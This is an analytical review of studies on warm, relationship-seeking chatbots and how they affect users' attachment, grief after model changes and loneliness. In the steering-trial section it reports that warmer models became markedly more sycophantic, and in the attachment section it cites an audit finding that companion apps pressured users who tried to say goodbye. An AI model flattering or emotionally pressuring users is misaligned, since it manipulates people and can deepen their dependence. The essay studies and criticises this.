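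Steering was also harder for users to override than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point, though the researchers tested them at settings of ±1.5, stronger than any used in the trials. Users could shift the unsteered model as easily as the instructed ones, so the main analysis compares the two positive settings with the two negative ones and leaves out zero, the unsteered setting.

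The comparison is between versions of the model that are warmer than usual and versions that are colder than usual, so part of any difference may come from the cold versions putting people off. Raising λ from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 37% to 89%. A participant who felt close to the warm model may therefore have been responding to its agreement as much as to its professed feelings.

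### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial recruited just over 2,000 UK adults, who talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Besides λ, the researchers randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants completed the trial.

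In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool each had a single conversation and were questioned again a month later. Comparing the two trials helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of a first impression. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

The warm and cold models both responded to what the participant had just said, and participants found them about equally helpful. The main trial therefore comes fairly close to testing what warmth and relational claims add to a responsive reply. It can't separate the effects of individual cues, because jokes, stated feelings, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience all increased together.

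### More of a friend, though still mostly a tool

The table gives the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models in the main trial. Each measure is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
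| Liking the AI | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The shift from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend was among the largest effects. It appeared within the first week and then held steady, which suggests that people decide early what sort of thing they are dealing with. But the average participant still placed even the warm models closer to a tool than to a friend.

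Participants' comfort in sharing personal information hardly depended on the model's manner. It averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, far higher than the other measures of attachment, and warmth raised it by only 2.5 points. Many people will evidently confide even in a cold, formal chatbot. This supports the view that some people value a chatbot as a place to say things, regardless of who or what is listening.

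Warmth did more to make AI seem conscious than to persuade people that it is. Most participants remained sceptical at the end, as a fictionalist would expect. Even so, belief rose by about five points after a month with a relationship-seeking model, while a single conversation produced no such change. The questions covered whether AI in general has feelings, is self-aware, and can experience pleasure or pain. The rise is awkward for fictionalism, because make-believe isn't supposed to change what people believe about the real world.

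### The strongest dose did not have the strongest effect

Participants' liking, separation distress, sense of friendship and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at the maximum of 1. Their belief in AI consciousness, however, rose steadily across the whole range.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that emotional displays and claims of lived experience put people off once they go beyond what people expect of a machine. If so, some of the participants' expectations were about how a machine ought to behave, as the researchers who propose machine-specific scripts would predict. The separate study of 297 people makes it unlikely that the drop came from the model being incoherent at the highest setting.

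The peak matters because commercial models are close to it. To compare them, the researchers scored the steered Llama alongside the 100 models in their survey, whose scores had risen by almost a point a year. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered Llama at about λ = 0.27. On these figures, a typical chatbot was already warmer than neutral, and making it somewhat warmer would have moved it closer to the dose that affected people most.

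That inference depends on a language model's scoring of single replies. A person who talks to a chatbot every day may notice things the scores don't capture, and a much more capable model may have different effects at the same level of warmth. The survey also ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models continued the trend.

### Memory did surprisingly little

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* counts a remembered past among the things that make a chatbot seem like someone. If so, access to earlier conversations should have made a clear difference in the trial. It had no effect on how much people liked the AI, how engaging they found it, or their health, but it moved the AI about three points towards "friend" and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

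Participants did notice the memory. Among those whose model had it, 84% said the model was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. Participants also rated warm models about nine points more personalised than cold ones, whether or not the models had memory. Kirk and colleagues think this illusion may have hidden some of the effect of real memory, because warm models seemed personalised even without it.

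A month of short conversations may also be too little time for a shared past to matter. The Replika users who grieved over a changed companion had used it for much longer, and by choice rather than in sessions scheduled by a researcher. The trial is good evidence that memory isn't needed for the early effects of warmth, but much weaker evidence about the effects of two years of stored conversations.

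The topic of conversation mattered more than memory. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the AI than those who debated policy, and 5.7 points higher on seeing it as a friend. The gap in reliance widened over the month. If the woman whose brother stopped phoning had used the same chatbot only to argue about the railways, she would probably have felt less need to return to it with her own problems, however warmly it argued.

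### Liking it less and missing it more

After the first conversation, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because the warm models had become less appealing and partly because the cold ones had become more so. Novelty probably explains some of this, as it may have for the desktop computers.

Warmth has its greatest advantage in single exchanges, so training on people's reactions to those exchanges would make models warmer than users want a month later, even if no company intended to make anyone dependent. This supports the broader version of the incentives view, which is about what developers optimise for.

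Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about two points a week across all the models. It rose faster with warmer models, by an estimated 1.2 points a week more at the warmest setting than at the coldest. Participants' sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with warmer models. In a good human relationship, excitement also wears off, but understanding usually deepens. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationships with AI create a desire for company without a matching sense of mutual understanding.

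To compare what participants said with what they did, the researchers told them at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could then say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the main trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who did not (66 versus 36 out of 100).

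Some of this was surely ordinary politeness, since 28% of people who had talked to the AI only once also said goodbye. The higher figure after a month suggests that repeated contact also makes people more likely to do so. The effect of warmth was less clear. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but many also did so to the coldest model, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall.

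After saying goodbye to the coldest model, 16% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Kirk and colleagues suspect that many had been curious about how such a functional system would respond to a social ritual. But people are unlikely to mind a cold reply unless they had hoped for a warmer one. This is probably the closest the trial came to observing an unmet expectation as it occurred. Since the coldest model gave the fewest relational cues, these participants may have brought the expectation from their experience of saying goodbye to people.

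### What the "number needed to harm" counts

Because averages can hide differences between people, Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's "liking" and "wanting" changed over the month. Liking meant how likeable and engaging the person found the AI, and wanting was measured by separation distress. Both rose in about 45% of participants and both fell in 19%. Another 13% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency because research on addiction describes a similar split.

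They then expressed the effect of warmth as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. For relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, the number is 20. If 1,000 people used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about 50 more of them would show the dependency pattern.

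Comparing a relationship-seeking model that discusses emotional topics with a relationship-avoiding one that debates politics gives a figure of 12, or about 83 more people in every 1,000. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in risk.

The name overstates what the researchers measured. They did not diagnose addiction, and the pattern does not include losing control over use, neglecting work or friends, or being unable to stop. A participant counts as a case if liking fell and sadness rose, even if both changes were small. Nearly a quarter of all participants showed the pattern, including people who had spent the month debating policy with a cold chatbot, so most cases would have occurred without a warm model.

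Novelty could also account for some of the additional cases. Wanting rose in about two-thirds of participants, so whether a person was placed in the dependency group depended largely on whether liking fell. Liking started higher for the warm models, so it had further to fall. When the researchers checked the size of the changes, they found larger gaps between wanting and liking in the conditions most like companionship, but fading novelty would also widen those gaps. The figures are useful as an early warning that some people may come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, but they don't measure how many people a chatbot harms.

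### No measurable benefit to health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on either score (−0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and +0.05 for social health). The confidence intervals largely rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

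People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model than to a cold one, by about three points, but the difference shrank over the month. People with warm models also felt considerably more understood, yet after four weeks they were no healthier or less lonely, which counts against the view that feeling heard is what helps. Defenders of that view could fairly reply that these were ordinary adults talking on a schedule, not isolated people seeking support.

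The choice of topic had a small, unexpected effect. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off, while the policy group had improved by 0.16 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an opportunity cost, meaning that people who spent the time on their feelings missed a benefit they could have had from something else. It is not obvious why debating UK policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health, and the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

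The trial therefore does not support the last step of the mismatch argument, at least for the average adult over four weeks. The average effect could still be close to zero if a few people were seriously harmed, or if some benefited while others got worse.

### How far this supports the mismatch argument

The trial shows that relational cues cause people to see an AI as more of a friend and to feel sadder when conversations end. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people already inclined to bond with machines chose the warmer ones. On the narrow question of whether cues change how people relate to an AI, the trial is much stronger evidence than interviews or Reddit posts.

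Moving a slider from "tool" towards "friend" doesn't show that relational cues activate a relational schema. Nobody asked participants whether they expected the AI to take their side, remember something important or be sorry when they left. A person can move the slider because the AI has a friendly manner, without expecting any of these things. Baldwin's reaction-time experiments suggest a more direct test. If talking to a warm chatbot made people quicker to recognise words of acceptance after reading about confiding in it, that would suggest they had an if-then expectation that confiding in it leads to acceptance.

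The differences between people are also hard to attribute to the cues. Before the trial, participants described their ideal AI assistant and said whether they thought it acceptable for AI to express emotions or have relationships with people. Those enthusiastic about social AI later scored higher on every sign of susceptibility, often by more than 15 points, as large a gap as the biggest effect of warmth. But in 104 tests, the researchers found no reliable difference in how particular groups responded to a warm model on emotional topics. The enthusiasts seem to have bonded more readily with whichever AI they got. Their expectations may have come from earlier experience with chatbots, from films or from friendships, but the trial doesn't show which.

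The rise in distress and the decline in feeling understood would both fit people expecting something from the AI and not getting it. Boredom would produce much the same pattern. People also felt less understood over time with the cold models, and anyone who has the same kind of conversation twenty times may feel that the AI has stopped noticing anything new. People's own accounts should help distinguish disappointment from boredom, since a disappointed person can usually name what was missing.

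Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They might have been sad because a companion was going away, or because a pleasant and paid routine was ending. Distress rose faster with warmer models, which suggests that the routine isn't the whole explanation. But a scheduled ending after a month is a mild form of loss, and everyone had agreed to it in advance.

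## Is the bond attachment, and what happens when it is broken?

Participants in the four-week trial grew sadder about conversations ending even as they felt less understood. Separation distress is one of the four functions that define attachment in the strict sense, but people can be sad to lose something they never sought out for comfort or used as a base for exploring the world. Users are attached to a chatbot in this sense only if their bond with it serves all four functions, and few researchers have checked whether it does.

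### Twelve studies and a loose word

In a critical review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 had measured. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports their conclusion that people form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't show attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

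Part of the trouble is that researchers have used clinical words for ordinary experiences. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported overlaps with finding comfort, but it doesn't show whether these students turned to Replika when upset, or would have missed it. Likewise, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself an addiction.

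The reviewers also separated robots from software, and scripted chatbots from systems that generate their own replies. An older person's fondness for an animal-like care robot in the same room may be weak evidence about a student's bond with an app.

The records of the review's first database search did not survive, so the team later checked each source against published records, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study. A verdict of "not shown" also doesn't mean attachment was absent, because a study that did not cover separation or exploration could not have detected it.

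Other reviewers make similar complaints. Mitchell and Jeon examined 30 studies of people and robots in *Exploring Emotional Connections* and, according to Dolan, think such work rarely builds on established attachment theory. Measures of dependence on AI have the same problem, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Some are based on symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and so may not distinguish people who need a chatbot for comfort from people who need it to get through a day's work. Others measure emotional closeness but not signs of dependence.

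### What the attachment measures pick up

Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan used attachment theory to study how people relate to AI (*Current Psychology*, described in Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*). Their scale has two dimensions, attachment anxiety and avoidance. According to Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI*, anxiety is a need for emotional reassurance from AI, and avoidance is a preference for keeping it at a distance.

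Avoidance and the need for reassurance are styles of handling closeness. The need for reassurance is related to finding comfort in distress, and avoidance is roughly the opposite of seeking closeness, but neither directly measures whether someone uses the chatbot as a secure base or is distressed by separation from it. Someone who tried a chatbot once and disliked confiding in it could score high on avoidance without having formed a bond with it.

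Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, interviewed ten people who had used companion apps for at least six months, then surveyed 612 people in mainland China. People who used the apps more often reported stronger emotional attachment (β = 0.44, meaning that one standard deviation more use went with 0.44 standard deviations more attachment). People with stronger attachment also reported greater wellbeing (β = 0.41) and a clearer sense of self (β = 0.51), and both were associated with a fuller social life offline.

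The survey measures emotional attachment as a single variable, so it can't show which functions a companion serves. Frequent use might be a form of seeking closeness, but Liu and colleagues treat it as a cause of attachment rather than part of it. We would expect the link with offline social life if the companion were a secure base that people left to do other things, but also if sociable people with a settled idea of themselves describe all their ties more warmly. Everyone answered the survey only once, so it can't separate these explanations.

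Julian De Freitas, whose audit found companion apps pressuring users who said goodbye, goes much further than Impram and Szabo. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection as no person can. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he argues that users show evidence of all four functions of attachment. For closeness, he cites a study of 14 Replika users who regularly used the chatbot on their lunch breaks or before bed.

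There is some evidence for the other functions too. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that the Reddit users studied by Laestadius and colleagues described Replika as both a safe haven in distress and a secure base that encouraged them to grow. But the evidence for each function comes largely from different people. If each of the four functions applied to half of all users, and the functions were unrelated, only one user in sixteen would have all four. The functions are surely related, so the true share would be higher, but we can't estimate it from separate studies of separate groups. This explains much of the disagreement between De Freitas and the reviewers, who accept that the bonds matter to people.

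Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) describes three models of attachment that researchers apply to AI. Under the treasured-object model, people are attached to an AI if it supports their sense of who they are. Under the pet model, they are attached if it stands in for human company. Only the human-relationship model requires the four functions. The paper cites a study in which nursing-home residents were about as attached to the robot dog Aibo as to a living dog, though they gave the robot a lower social status. A result like that is enough to show attachment under the pet model but not under the human-relationship model.

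### Replika in February 2023

Separation distress is hard to observe while a companion chatbot is working normally. When a company changes or closes one, thousands of people lose it at the same time, for reasons unrelated to any one user's state of mind, so these events resemble natural experiments.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

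De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, there were about 23 negative posts a day and about as many positive ones. Afterwards, there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points on average. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four around another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and the general irritation that updates cause can't account for the change.

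This update upset people, but it is less clear from the posts which emotion was strongest. Sadness was the most common emotion afterwards, but not significantly more common than anger, fear or surprise. The daily number of posts also rose steeply, so some of the shift may come from people who seldom posted until they had a complaint.

A survey in the same paper comes closer to separating grief from annoyance. With help from Replika's chief executive, the researchers recruited 120 users and asked them to imagine that various things had ceased to exist, including their Replika, favourite app, favourite brand, car and pet. Participants rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, and then how much they would mourn. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except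 a pet. Mourning ratings averaged 75 out of 100 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand.

The difference between the two ratings is some of the best evidence that a companion is more to its users than a product they like. But the losses were imaginary, and the sample came from Replika's official forums, where almost half saw their companion as a partner. The hours people spent with something each week also explained more of the variation in mourning (17%) than what kind of thing it was (6%), though the kind of thing still mattered after the researchers controlled for hours. Much of what people expected to mourn may therefore have been a daily habit.

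### The same test on ChatGPT

A later study by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also examined a second event. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which many had found warmer. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts about the two products from the 30 days before and after each update.

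| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of loss-related posts that mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |
| Warning | Abrupt removal | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 beforehand |
| Return of the old version | After seven weeks, for earlier users | Within days, as a legacy option |

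Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The shift was larger among Replika users, which fits the idea that people lose more when they have used a product for intimacy. But Replika's users also got less warning, and they spent the whole 30-day period without the old version, whereas OpenAI restored GPT-4o early in the corresponding period. Either difference could have contributed to the larger shift.

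The mental health figures cover only posts that already expressed a loss, so they don't mean that a fifth of Replika's users were in crisis. Using a word such as "depressed" in a post also doesn't show that the poster had been diagnosed with depression. De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and he expects average users to react less strongly but in the same direction.

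In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the #Keep4o protest on X. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025 and coded what each was about. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, for instance as a friend or companion. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as having built a business around it, and 6% expressed both. More than half the posts fitted none of the researchers' ten codes.

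One person called GPT-4o "my safe haven", a term from attachment theory. Another called it a partner in their creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. A third objected to having no say: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights. This is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak, because Lai measured both the loss of choice and the appeal to rights by searching the posts for related kinds of language. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

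OpenAI's reversal was temporary. It later scheduled GPT-4o's final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder.

### What users think they have lost

Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people in close, mostly romantic relationships with chatbots and found three kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is about whether the company will alter or withdraw the companion. Ontological uncertainty is about what the companion is and whether it can think or feel. Normative uncertainty is about whether such a relationship is legitimate and what rules it should follow. These distinctions help explain why people react so differently to the same event. The participants were young, with an average age of 26, and had used chatbots for about six months on average, so they had less history to lose than many Replika users.

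When the platform changes, a user loses the ability to predict how the companion will behave. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people with ChatGPT companions trying to regain that ability by writing instructions for the companion's behaviour or moving it to another service. Some succeed well enough to continue the relationship. Of the three kinds of loss, this is the most practical and the easiest for a company to prevent.

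Whether a companion can be successfully moved to another service depends partly on what the user thinks it is. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks studied how its users made sense of the shutdown. According to Lai's account of that work, users spoke of deletion, departure and death. Those who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within the app mourned an irreversible death. Scientific American reports that Banks found deep grief even among people who knew the companion wasn't a person.

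The closure was the same for everyone, so the difference came from what people believed had been running on the app. Unlike someone who loses a friend, the grieving woman in the earlier example might not know whether a new chatbot was the one she had confided in, if it had read a full record of what she said about her mother.

Other people may not accept that there is anything to mourn. Someone whose chatbot has changed may get jokes instead of the condolences and time off work that a widow gets. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, found it in several accounts of altered or lost companions. Users often looked for recognition in online forums, and some eventually put more time into relationships with people.

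Alcívar Ponce and colleagues interpret these findings cautiously. The evidence of symptoms such as insomnia and depression came largely from users' interviews and online posts, not from standard clinical questionnaires. The studies show that distress accompanied the loss of a companion, but not how much of it predated the loss. The reviewers also considered only open-access papers, so they may have missed relevant work.

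### Character.AI goes to auction

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI, which has faced lawsuits over harm to young users, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running and that they could export their data. It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and said it would wind the platform down if it could not. For the next seven weeks, users could not know whether they would still have their characters at the end of the winter.

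On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid as more than $32 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a mystery company. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Under the platform deal, accounts, characters and chat histories will pass to the new owner so that users can carry on without interruption, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

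The earlier objection to "I'll always be here" was that the company, not the chatbot, decides whether the companion continues to exist. In a bankruptcy, the company can't decide either. Even an owner who sincerely wanted to keep every character running would have needed a bidder and a judge to agree. If the sale goes through, the promise will hold for adults only because somebody bought the platform, and it will fail for a 16-year-old even though the platform survives.

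The buyer is acquiring the AI models along with the chats, which should help the characters stay recognisable, but the buyer could later replace those models.

Replika's update was sudden, but here everybody had notice, so researchers could survey users with standard measures of grief, anxiety and attachment before the transfer and again some months after it. They could compare users whose accounts move with those whose accounts don't, although the two groups will also differ in age.

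### A partner, a product, a story or a routine

Attachment theory predicts grief after an update, but people also grieve for things they are not attached to in the strict sense. Some of the reaction looks like that of customers who have lost a product. Users complained about broken workflows and about losing choices they had paid for, and Replika's users expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them as much as losing Replika. Customers can be passionate about a product without seeing it as a partner, as the reaction to New Coke showed. But Replika's users gave higher ratings for mourning Replika than for mourning the app, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation for their grief.

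The loss of a story explains some of the rest. A Soulmate user who rebuilt a companion elsewhere treated it much as readers treat a character who moves to a new publisher. This explanation is weaker for people who thought the original had died and no copy could replace it, but it is still possible, because viewers can feel the same way about a recast role.

Loss of routine is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because expected mourning closely tracked hours of use. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes Chris Smith, who spent a Valentine's date with his ChatGPT companion, Sol, photographing the moon through a telescope in his backyard. If Sol changed, he could still photograph the moon, but he might lose the habit. People also miss shared activities when a human relationship ends, so evidence of a lost routine doesn't rule out other losses.

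To tell attachment from the alternatives, researchers would need to know what the companion did for people before it changed. Someone could reasonably be called attached if they had regularly sought the companion out, calmed down with its help and been braver elsewhere because of it, and if losing it then caused distress that an equally capable replacement didn't relieve. Some of the people who wrote about Replika and GPT-4o probably fit that description. None of these studies measured all four functions in the same people before a loss and then followed them through it, so they don't show how many people fit it.

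For the mismatch argument to hold, an unmet expectation has to cause harm, but users don't have to be attached in the strict sense. The evidence from the updates comes closer to showing such harm than anything in the four-week trial. Users had expected the same companion to be there the next day, and the comparisons with another year and another update make it likely that the change caused their distress. But the studies of posts covered only about a month after each update, which is too short to show lasting harm. The expectation may also have been an ordinary one, since customers expect a favourite app to stay as it is. The clearest sign that it was more personal is that some Replika users felt their companion had rejected them, which people don't usually feel when an app loses a feature.

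These cases do not fit easily with the view that product incentives cause the harm. Luka removed erotic role-play after a regulator acted to protect children, and GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than the model it replaced. In both cases the distress followed a change that critics of engagement-driven design might have welcomed. Defenders of the incentives view can answer that users would have had less to lose if the companies had not first sold them a feature, or trained a model, that was so hard to give up.

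## Does companionship from AI relieve or deepen loneliness over time?

Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of the ones they want. Even a chatbot that never changes or disappears could ease loneliness by providing company, or deepen it by taking the place of people. Both could happen to the same person. The grieving woman might go to bed calmer every night for a year and still end the year lonelier, if talking to the chatbot gradually replaced phoning her friends. Evidence that a chatbot helps for an evening is therefore weak evidence about its effect over a year.

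### Fifteen minutes of company

The strongest evidence that AI companionship relieves loneliness comes from short experiments. In one, run in April 2023, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| What participants did | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
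|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human partner had almost the same small effect (d = 0.25 and 0.24). The human was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is equal to a friend. The groups were also small, with 32 to 58 people in each, because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included those who had misunderstood the question.

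People who knew they were talking to a machine got about as much relief as those who believed it was human. This is consistent with the views of both the defenders of chatbot support and the fictionalists, since neither group thinks the comfort depends on deception.

A later experiment tested why the conversations helped. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. One was a caring companion, another was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third would only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. Participants' ratings of feeling heard averaged 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the third chatbot. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained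 more of the companion's advantage than the chatbot's perceived competence did.

This result is the clearest evidence on loneliness for the "feeling heard" view. Its main weakness is that people rated how heard they felt and how lonely they were in the same sitting, so a pleasant conversation could have improved both ratings without one causing the other.

### A week of daily conversations

In another of their experiments, people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot companion that remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who finished the week with the chatbot, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session (d = 0.20), with the largest drop on the first day. After their sessions, they were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days.

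It's less clear that the relief accumulated. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 points a day without it, so the chatbot can't explain the decline. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. The experiment shows that people could get the same relief again each day, which is useful, but not that they needed it any less by the end of the week. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes the finding as "momentary relief from loneliness", which seems about right.

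### A fellow student or a chatbot called Sam

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether daily conversations have a more lasting effect on loneliness. The 296 participants were in their first semester at university, when many students have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

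404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other groups. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, therefore reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence in a journal. But UBC's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. A chatbot may change how people feel just after a conversation more than how lonely they are in general, which would explain the contrast with the 15-minute experiment.

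This is a serious problem for the view that feeling heard is what helps. The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners. If receiving understanding were enough, Sam's group should have done at least as well. A defender could answer that expressing empathy doesn't guarantee that the other person feels heard, particularly when people discount sympathy from a machine. That may be true, but it would still mean that a well-designed chatbot did not produce enough of the feeling to make a difference two weeks later.

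Li's explanation, which she gave to UBC, is that people can receive a great deal from a chatbot but "never have the chance to give something back". The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than others did towards a fellow student. Her explanation matches Smith and colleagues' point that people also benefit from giving support.

The students' behaviour suggests that they didn't treat Sam as a friend who might need comforting. This fits the idea that people have separate expectations of machines better than it fits the mismatch argument. The chatbot lacked something that a friend provides, which seems to favour the mismatch argument, but someone can miss out on a benefit without having expected it. Sam also did no measurable harm, and the researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

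Texting a stranger may also have worked better for more practical reasons. A fellow student can invite you to a party, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises the possibility that human peers help by connecting people to wider social networks. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details. These students had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with. Pairing students with strangers in another country would help separate the benefit of giving support from that of a possible new friend on campus.

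### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Sam was made for an experiment, so it may not represent commercial companions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a commercial companion, Replika, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the week-long experiment.

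The groups did differ on one measure. Replika users reported a stronger desire for connection than the people playing games after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and two weeks (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference had gone by the last day. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. A high score might mean that Replika had made people want to see friends, or that it had heightened a need it couldn't meet. The trial can't show which is correct, though the mismatch argument would predict the second.

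The researchers also examined whether anthropomorphism was a mediator, an intermediate step through which one thing affects another. People who wanted more connection at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika, and those who did so reported that it affected their social lives more. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and reporting an effect. Loneliness at the start did not predict how human Replika seemed.

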